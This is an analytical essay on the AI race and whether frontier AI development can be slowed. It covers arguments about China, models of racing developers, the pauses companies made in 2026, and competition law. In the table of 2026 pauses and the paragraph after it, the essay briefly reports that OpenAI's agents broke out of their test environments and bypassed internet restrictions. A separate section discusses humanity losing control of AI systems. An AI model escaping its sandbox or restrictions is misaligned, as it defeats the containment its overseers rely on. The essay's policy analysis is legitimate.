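By the mid-2020s, politicians and companies had turned the argument into one about China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The next year Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by choosing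 to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these and many similar statements.

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson used this argument to oppose a moratorium. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* quotes him as saying on CNN on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days later he told reporters the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, with serious implications for national security. It reports that he also rejected a transnational agency to regulate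 AI.

The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so these statements are good evidence of why a moratorium had little chance there. They are weaker evidence that China was the deciding reason, because Johnson also told CNN that government regulation could "smother American innovation", an objection that would apply even if America had no rival. The argument did not persuade everyone in Congress. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate legislation to slow things down.

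Johnson's position contains a tension. He said that the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to. But if a slower pace would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress or the companies chose it. He could reply that companies can speed up again more easily than Congress can repeal a law, but a law that expired after six months would mostly address that concern.

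### Three ways research can move

Talk of research "moving" covers three different things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

In the most literal version of this view, companies would move their laboratories abroad or researchers would take jobs there. OpenAI told a British government consultation in 2025 that companies decide where to train models partly on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. In the same year, Anthropic warned the White House that American developers might have to move overseas because of a shortage of energy. Regulation is therefore only one of the things that could make a laboratory move. A government can make moving less attractive by banning domestic sales of models that companies trained abroad in breach of its limits.

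Substitution happens when a restricted company falls behind and a foreign rival takes the lead, without anyone having to move. The rival may speed up because it attracts the customers and investment that the restricted company has lost, or it may continue at its old pace and still reach new capabilities first. This is the mechanism behind Johnson's remark about China. A ban on selling models trained abroad would do little to prevent substitution, since a Chinese developer has a large domestic market.

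Concealment means the work continues in secret. A company might hide a training run from its regulator, or a government might ban private research and continue its own in a military laboratory. Concealment could reduce the amount of research but make the remaining work more dangerous, because outside researchers could not examine the systems or warn anyone about them. It is also the hardest mechanism to measure, since those involved try to leave no evidence.

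Displacement matters especially for catastrophic risk. When a factory moves abroad to escape a rule on local air pollution, the air at home still gets cleaner. But if one careless developer anywhere could cause a global catastrophe, a country gains little from making its own developers safe unless developers elsewhere are safe too, or something stops their systems from doing harm.

### How much research moves

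As a hypothetical example of partial displacement, suppose a restriction reduces frontier research at home by 100 units and increases it abroad by 30. Displacement is then 30%, and the world total falls by 70 units.

Displacement should include only the growth in foreign research that the restriction causes. If the restriction cuts domestic research by 100 units, and foreign research grows by 50 units but would have grown by 20 anyway, displacement is 30%. This matters because AI research is growing in many countries, and a critic could easily blame the restriction for all of that growth.

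If 30% of the restricted research moves elsewhere, the restriction still reduces research worldwide, but less efficiently. For every 100 units of research the country gives up, the world total falls by 70, so the country gives up about 43% more research for each unit removed than it would if none moved.

The calculation changes if research abroad is more dangerous than research at home. If 30% of the restricted research moves abroad, the restriction increases the total danger only if that research becomes more than 3.3 times as dangerous (100 divided by 30). At 50% displacement the threshold is 2 times, and at 80% it is 1.25. Someone who thinks foreign laboratories are only slightly less careful therefore has to expect almost complete displacement before concluding that a restriction backfires, while someone who expects a foreign army to do the work without any safeguards can conclude this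 at a much lower rate. Displacement could also exceed 100% if a rival saw the restriction as an opportunity and started a crash programme.

### Who gets there first

The example above treats every unit of research alike. But if the danger comes from the first system to reach a particular capability, the date it does so matters more than the total amount of research.

Suppose an American developer would reach the dangerous capability in month 24 and its nearest Chinese rival in month 33. The follower lag, the time by which the next developer trails the leader, is nine months. The United States now pauses its research, but China does not. The table shows the results for two kinds of follower. One does its own research without needing the leader. The other only copies, so at any moment it has reached whatever the leader had reached nine months earlier.

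| Length of American pause | First arrival if the follower is independent | First arrival if the follower only copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24, United States | Month 24, United States |
| 6 months | Month 30, United States | Month 30, United States |
| 12 months | Month 33, China | Month 36, United States |
| 24 months | Month 33, China | Month 48, United States |
| Indefinite | Month 33, China | Never |

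With an independent follower, the pause delays the dangerous moment by its own length or by nine months, whichever is shorter. Extending the pause beyond nine months adds no delay and gives China the lead. This would happen even if China did no extra research. Displacement, as measured in the earlier example, would then be zero, but the capability would still arrive by month 33.

On these assumptions, Johnson is right about a long pause by one country but less obviously right about a short one. A six-month pause would postpone the danger by six months and still leave the United States three months ahead.

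A country with a nine-month lead might still do better to save it for a later pause. It can use the lead only once, and safety researchers might learn more from nine months with a nearly dangerous model than from nine months with today's models. But this is an argument about when to slow down, and waiting helps only if someone will actually make the leading developers slow down when the time comes.

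The copying follower, by contrast, catches up with the leader's last model nine months into the pause and then has nothing left to copy. A pause of any length therefore delays the danger by the same amount of time, although the leader temporarily loses its advantage.

Real followers probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose the follower, once it had caught up, could continue alone at half its usual pace. If the American pause were indefinite, the follower would spend nine months catching up and then 48 months on the remaining work, which would otherwise take 24. It would reach the capability in month 57, a delay of 33 months, more than three times the original lag. The case for a one-country pause therefore depends heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader.

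### What the race argument assumes

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing. He asks whether cutting regulation would then make a country safer. He thinks it would only if three assumptions all hold:

- A burst of speed produces a durable lead, one that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Regulation slows innovation enough to matter in the race.
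- Reaching the frontier first improves national security by more than fast, lightly governed deployment harms it.

Defenders of the race argument have reasons to expect a durable lead. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and customers find it hard to switch models once they have built one into their software. Abiri replies that the lead has shrunk anyway. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. (A gap in votes is only a rough guide to a lag in months.)

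Better algorithms are one reason a follower with fewer chips can catch up. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the improvement at about threefold a year, so developers need roughly a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, a follower with a third of the leader's computing could match the leader's present performance in about a year, other things being equal. But some of those better algorithms presumably come from the leader, so the follower might improve more slowly if the leader stopped.

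Abiri's reply weakens the case for racing, but a short lag also limits what a one-country pause can achieve, as the table shows. This doesn't contradict Abiri, who argues for regulation rather than a pause. However, supporters of a long unilateral pause cannot simply rely on his evidence.

Defenders of this view answer that a short lead might be enough. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain advantages that compound until nobody can overcome them. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become very large. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, but he doubts that it would.

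Opponents of regulation say that compliance diverts money from research, that a review lasting months is ruinous in a fast-moving field, and that founders and investors will leave. Abiri answers with cases in which regulation did less harm than people feared, or even helped. For example, the median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of approvals rose. He also disputes that Chinese companies work without constraint. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment.

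These examples support rules on testing and disclosure better than they support limits on research. The drug figures compare slow regulation with faster regulation, not with no regulation. A cap on training is meant to slow research, so nobody can defend it by arguing that research would continue at the same pace. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Anyone who wants to restrict frontier research has to grant the defenders' point about cost and argue that the protection is worth it.

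The remaining assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer. Defenders argue that a country with the best technology can deter its enemies. According to Abiri, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. By September 2026, Amodei was calling on developers to slow down. Abiri replies that rivals obtain the same capabilities within months, so the winner faces lasting new dangers in exchange for a brief advantage. For example, an American model that helps terrorists design a virus threatens Americans however far behind China is.

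A defender could answer that the dangers would arrive anyway, in foreign models, and that the American government would at least have better tools for defence if it led. That is a reasonable argument for spending heavily on defence, but a poor one against testing American models for dangerous abilities, because the tests would help the government find out what it has to defend against.

### Whether an American pause would also slow China

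The day after Johnson spoke to reporters, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the opposite claim, that stopping the most extreme American development would slow China down as well. According to MeriTalk, he proposed that companies pause work on the most advanced systems while the government created an agency to oversee AI safety and pursued an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China". He argued that the pause would help even before a treaty because "Chinese models currently get trained on American models".

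Casar thinks China is closer to the copying follower in the worked example. He is probably referring to distillation. If Chinese developers depend on it heavily, Johnson's objection is much weaker, because China could not easily continue alone. Racing would also do less to widen the American lead, since each new American model would help China build its own next model.

However, a pause would hardly slow Chinese developers if it were shorter than their lag behind American developers, because they could go on learning from existing American models until they had matched them. The effect of a longer pause would depend on how much original research they could do, which Casar does not estimate in his quoted remarks. If distillation is the main problem, the government could also try to block foreign developers' access to American models without stopping American research, though the June 2026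 order against Anthropic showed that such a measure can be blunt and legally doubtful.

Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at the same event that it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to respond to American limits by adopting its own. This is a fair objection to relying on goodwill, and Casar did say that American guardrails would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. But it doesn't address Casar's claim about copying, because if China needs new American models to make progress, a pause would slow it down even if its leaders didn't want to cooperate.

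### Winning a race to an uncontrollable system

Casar also rejected the idea that the race has a prize. He compared it to racing a car towards a cliff, where the winner is the first to go over the edge.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to AGI. Two are familiar from earlier arms races, namely that a rival may win or that the competition may start a war. The less familiar danger is that humanity loses control of the systems altogether. President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", depends on the assumption that the winning country would control what it had built. If it couldn't, being first would not give it power over anyone, and its own citizens would be in as much danger as everyone else.

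This is a good reply to the claim that America must win, but it doesn't justify a long pause by one country. If nobody can control the system and an independent follower would build it nine months after the leader, pausing the leader delays the catastrophe by only nine months. The argument supports stopping both countries, which is why Casar wants a treaty as well as a pause.

The case for racing is stronger if control is difficult but possible. A careful leader might then use its lead to make the system safe, while a careless follower might not. McGinnis made a similar point when he wrote that the United States and other advanced industrial nations were more likely than others to take account of the dangers. The argument holds only if the leader is more careful than its rival and stops racing in time, and racing makes both less likely. Johnson would leave the decision to companies that are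 also competing with one another.

It also matters whether the rival is trying to win. Abiri finds that Chinese leaders use the language of strategic competition too, and notes that Beijing dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules. He warns, however, that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both could be right, since a government can want a strong AI industry without trying to build a system that nobody can control. If so, an American push for superintelligence might persuade China to start its own.

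## The view that no developer can slow down alone

Company heads argue, much as the Speaker of the House does about China, that if one developer slows down, its rivals will take its customers and staff, and somebody will build the dangerous system anyway. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

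Many outside experts also think that competition makes AI more dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity score. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, without new precautions, it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to 10% or less. These estimates have the same weakness as other forecasts of unprecedented events.

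### How a developer can warn and continue

Company heads who fear a catastrophe but keep building usually believe that others will go on regardless and that the outcome will be safer if their company takes part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how people build AI, so a careful developer can lower the risk from the whole industry, partly by publishing safety methods that other companies can copy. He also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says that those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

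Suppose a developer believes that its rivals will build a powerful system whatever it does, and that their system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the developer joins the race, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and it thinks its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. Joining would then lower the overall risk to 16.7%, as long as it doesn't change how the rivals behave. The developer can therefore sincerely call the danger enormous and still think that quitting would increase it.

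But a careful developer's presence may change how its rivals behave. If the extra competition raises their risk from 20% to 25%, the benefit disappears, and any further increase makes the world more dangerous than it would have been without the careful developer. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Nobody has measured either effect, so a developer that believes its presence helps is relying largely on its own judgment of its conduct.

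### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could push developers into risks that none of them wants. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Their model works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and the same maximum, μ.
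2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", *e*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

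The three researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose two teams each have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that level, another cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so they stop, leaving a 50% chance of disaster.

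Both teams would have preferred full safety. Each would then have had an even chance of winning, and the winner would have been certain to succeed, so each team's position would have been worth 0.5. In the equilibrium, each still has an even chance of winning, but the winner succeeds only half the time, so the position is worth 0.25. However, a team that returned to full safety alone would mostly help its careless rival win.

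If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero when μ is at least *en*. The paper has separate formulas for when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table uses all three formulas.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
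|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ rises to 2, so skill matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

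The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that whoever finishes first decides the outcome for everyone and that precautions always slow a team down. If customers preferred safer systems, or if finishing a close second were nearly as good as finishing first, a team would gain less by cutting corners. Enmity between teams matters just as much. With no enmity, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are.

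The model is also relevant to Amodei's claim that a careful entrant helps. A single team takes full precautions because it has no competitors, and in the simplest version of the example each new entrant adds danger. But in the model all teams are equally good at safety and cannot learn from each other, so it leaves out the benefits Amodei expects.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams merge or build trust. OpenAI made a similar promise in its charter, which commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic still compete, and the charter leaves much room to argue about which projects qualify.

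### More companies and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total budget is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

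Staying in the race can be rational even when every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, because a catastrophe would also hit the companies that dropped out. Suppose there are three companies, the winner's prize is worth 100, each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. The winner can then expect to gain 40 from the prize and lose 60 from a catastrophe, a net loss of 20, so all three would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out still expects to lose 60, while a one-in-three chance of the prize reduces the expected loss to about 47. Quitting would be better only if it cut the risk from 60% to below about 47%. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models states that speed up despite the danger for a similar reason, since they would lose more than the money they invested if they failed.

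The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. It also implies that when there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can make them safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. A legislated cap on computing power could therefore backfire. The economists are more hopeful about commitments. If a company can convince its rivals that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too.

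Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less hopeful about one company's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Delay helps because it gives safety research longer to produce results. But if there are three companies, one that delays by a month reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own systems, while bearing the whole commercial cost of the delay.

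Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. The threshold is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a prize share of one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. For companies bound by a common rule, it would be only 0.25%, because none of them would fall behind another.

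| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

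If the prize makes up a quarter of what three companies stand to gain, they devote only 8% of their computing to capability research, and the risk is 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they devote 95%, and the risk is 81%.

If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That is a meaningful reduction, but on the paper's formulas, the company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred, and it ends up roughly a fifth worse off than if it had kept racing. Under the common rule, all three would be more than three times better off.

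These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, and chose a value of *κ* that produces this result. The model therefore estimates how strong competition would have to be to explain the racing, but cannot show that competition causes it. If the starting risk is 25%, competition for the prize accounts on average for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. The case for delay also depends on safety research working. If it produced nothing, a slower pace would only add months of exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. The model leaves out foreign rivals.

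Gan also applies this analysis to the White House Accord. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before. If every company raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If they also followed a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

These models explain why companies continue, but not why governments let them. A problem that no company can solve alone is a common reason to pass a law, so a legislator who accepts this view should be more willing to restrict research, unless foreign developers would take it over.

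### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors predict when every team knows where the others stand, since only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without being overtaken. It is also good evidence that competition shaped a decision at one of the companies that had warned most loudly about AI's risks.

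In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

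Amodei asked for more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though he adds that this does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
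- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which slowed it little. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a company that slows down alone cannot expect to keep that advantage.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership dismissed the proposal. The companies had publicly agreed that they should all slow down, but not on how fast to go.

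Some developers stopped particular kinds of work. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and, for November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Google information comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

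| Company and month | What it paused | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Anthropic paused different work |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused different work |
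| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had better safeguards | Google began to roll out its Gemini 4 models within weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model, and general release of new ones | Training: at least six weeks, until January. Release: no fixed date | Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |

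OpenAI began rolling out its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run resumed. It then dropped plans to release a successor in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

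These pauses show that a developer can slow down alone, but they are weaker evidence that one can do so for long. OpenAI's pauses came after its own agents had broken out of their test environments, so they resemble a manufacturer stopping production to fix a fault, which a company may do out of ordinary self-interest.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. He considers six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

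Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of models separate a self-improving AI from the dangerous level of capability, so waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days. Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, so even this delay is provisional. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's view that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

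Anthropic could absorb a six-week delay and was willing to try one of 14 days, but it asked for a law before going much further. This is roughly what one would expect from the theoretical models for a company with a small lead.

### Competition law

A developer that pauses on its own breaks no competition law, but rivals that agree to pause together might. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better models looks a lot like such a restriction.

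In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) responded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. He points out that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win it. He says this risk may discourage them from agreeing to pause when models breach a safety threshold, sharing incident reports, or pooling computing power for safety tests. Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to explain what the law allows.

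AI companies still have little guidance on how antitrust law applies to collaboration between them. In February 2026 the federal antitrust agencies opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, responded that the agencies should mainly ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement to pause frontier research could fail that test because it would deliberately suppress some innovation.

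Courts often weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but greater safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said competition was making them careless.

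Amodei has said that governments may need to facilitate such discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. Even a narrow exemption would let competitors discuss when their next models will be ready, which is commercially valuable information.

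Competition law is an obstacle only to private agreements. A statute could set the same limit for every developer without requiring them to agree on anything. Competition law therefore helps explain why the companies have no pact, but it gives Congress no reason to avoid setting a limit.

### Whether the argument is an excuse

"Someone else will do it" is a convenient belief for anyone who makes money by doing it, because it lets a company collect the revenue and shift the blame to its competitors. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this reasoning, which the writer describes as the standard answer to students who ask why anyone is still building frontier AI systems.

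Calls for everyone to slow down can also serve the company in the lead, which has an obvious reason to like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company's June call for a slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed for the sale. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes an objection like LeCun's, that regulation would strengthen the largest companies. This objection applies less to Amodei's proposals, which would cover only frontier companies, but a newcomer would still face the rules as soon as it caught up.

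UChicago Harris gives the economists' reply that a company can call for regulation while spending billions on development without contradicting itself. A company trapped in a race may want common rules because they would relieve the pressure to neglect safety. But a purely selfish company would say much the same things as a deeply worried one, so what companies give up is better evidence of their motives. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of concern, and supporting a law that made the company lose its lead would be too.

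The claim that no developer can slow down alone serves developers' interests, but it could still be true. It depends on whether competitors would continue, and Google released four frontier models while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some of their own work.

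## The view that the benefits are worth the risk

Some people would continue frontier AI research even if everyone else slowed down, whereas a company that says it cannot slow down alone implies that it would if others did. They accept that AI might cause a catastrophe, but they think delay would be worse, because people will die of diseases that better AI could have cured, and growth and knowledge will come later or not at all.

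### Permission and precaution

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for more than three decades that people should be able to build new technology without first asking permission. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this "permissionless innovation" with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) recommended a discussion in which LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng accepted that policy would have to deal with the risks of particular applications, but thought that stopping development of the underlying technology would be a serious mistake.

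According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should handle specific abuses. Under this approach, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself. Thierer's test excludes severe dangers that are years away or hard to prove before anyone has weighed them against the benefits, so his position rests partly on doubts about the evidence.

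The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argues against delay more bluntly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this "a form of murder". But he hardly accepts that the risk exists. In an essay a few months earlier, he had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error.

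Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons were "a real threat model, obviously". But he is sceptical of regulation, and he thinks a democratic government is meant to react to what its people want.

### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledges a greater risk than any of them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make extinction from AI a respectable subject, and he co-wrote the model of racing teams described earlier. Yet Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people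 die every day, most from ageing and disease, and a superintelligent system might find cures.

His simplest calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. If AI added only 20 years instead, the cut-off would be 33%.

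That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most proposals to restrict research would delay it, so it is more relevant to ask how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 20% today. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so 99.25% would still be alive after a one-year delay. On Bostrom's reasoning, the delay is worthwhile for the average person if it cuts the risk to below about 19.4%. Safety research should easily achieve that reduction if it is making any real progress.

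Bostrom's own timing models require a larger drop in risk to justify delay, to about 17.9%, because they assume that one person in 40 dies each year. This fits a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it is about three times the actual death rate, so the models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Even so, waiting is often the best choice under these models. The best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is zero when the initial risk is low and much longer when the risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

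He would prefer most of the delay to come late, for the same reason that a country might save its lead for a later pause. Once developers have a system capable of general intelligence, he expects safety research to progress rapidly for some months and then bring diminishing returns. He advises developers to move quickly until they have such a system, then pause briefly before full deployment. But they would have to stop just as they came close to an enormous commercial reward. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent.

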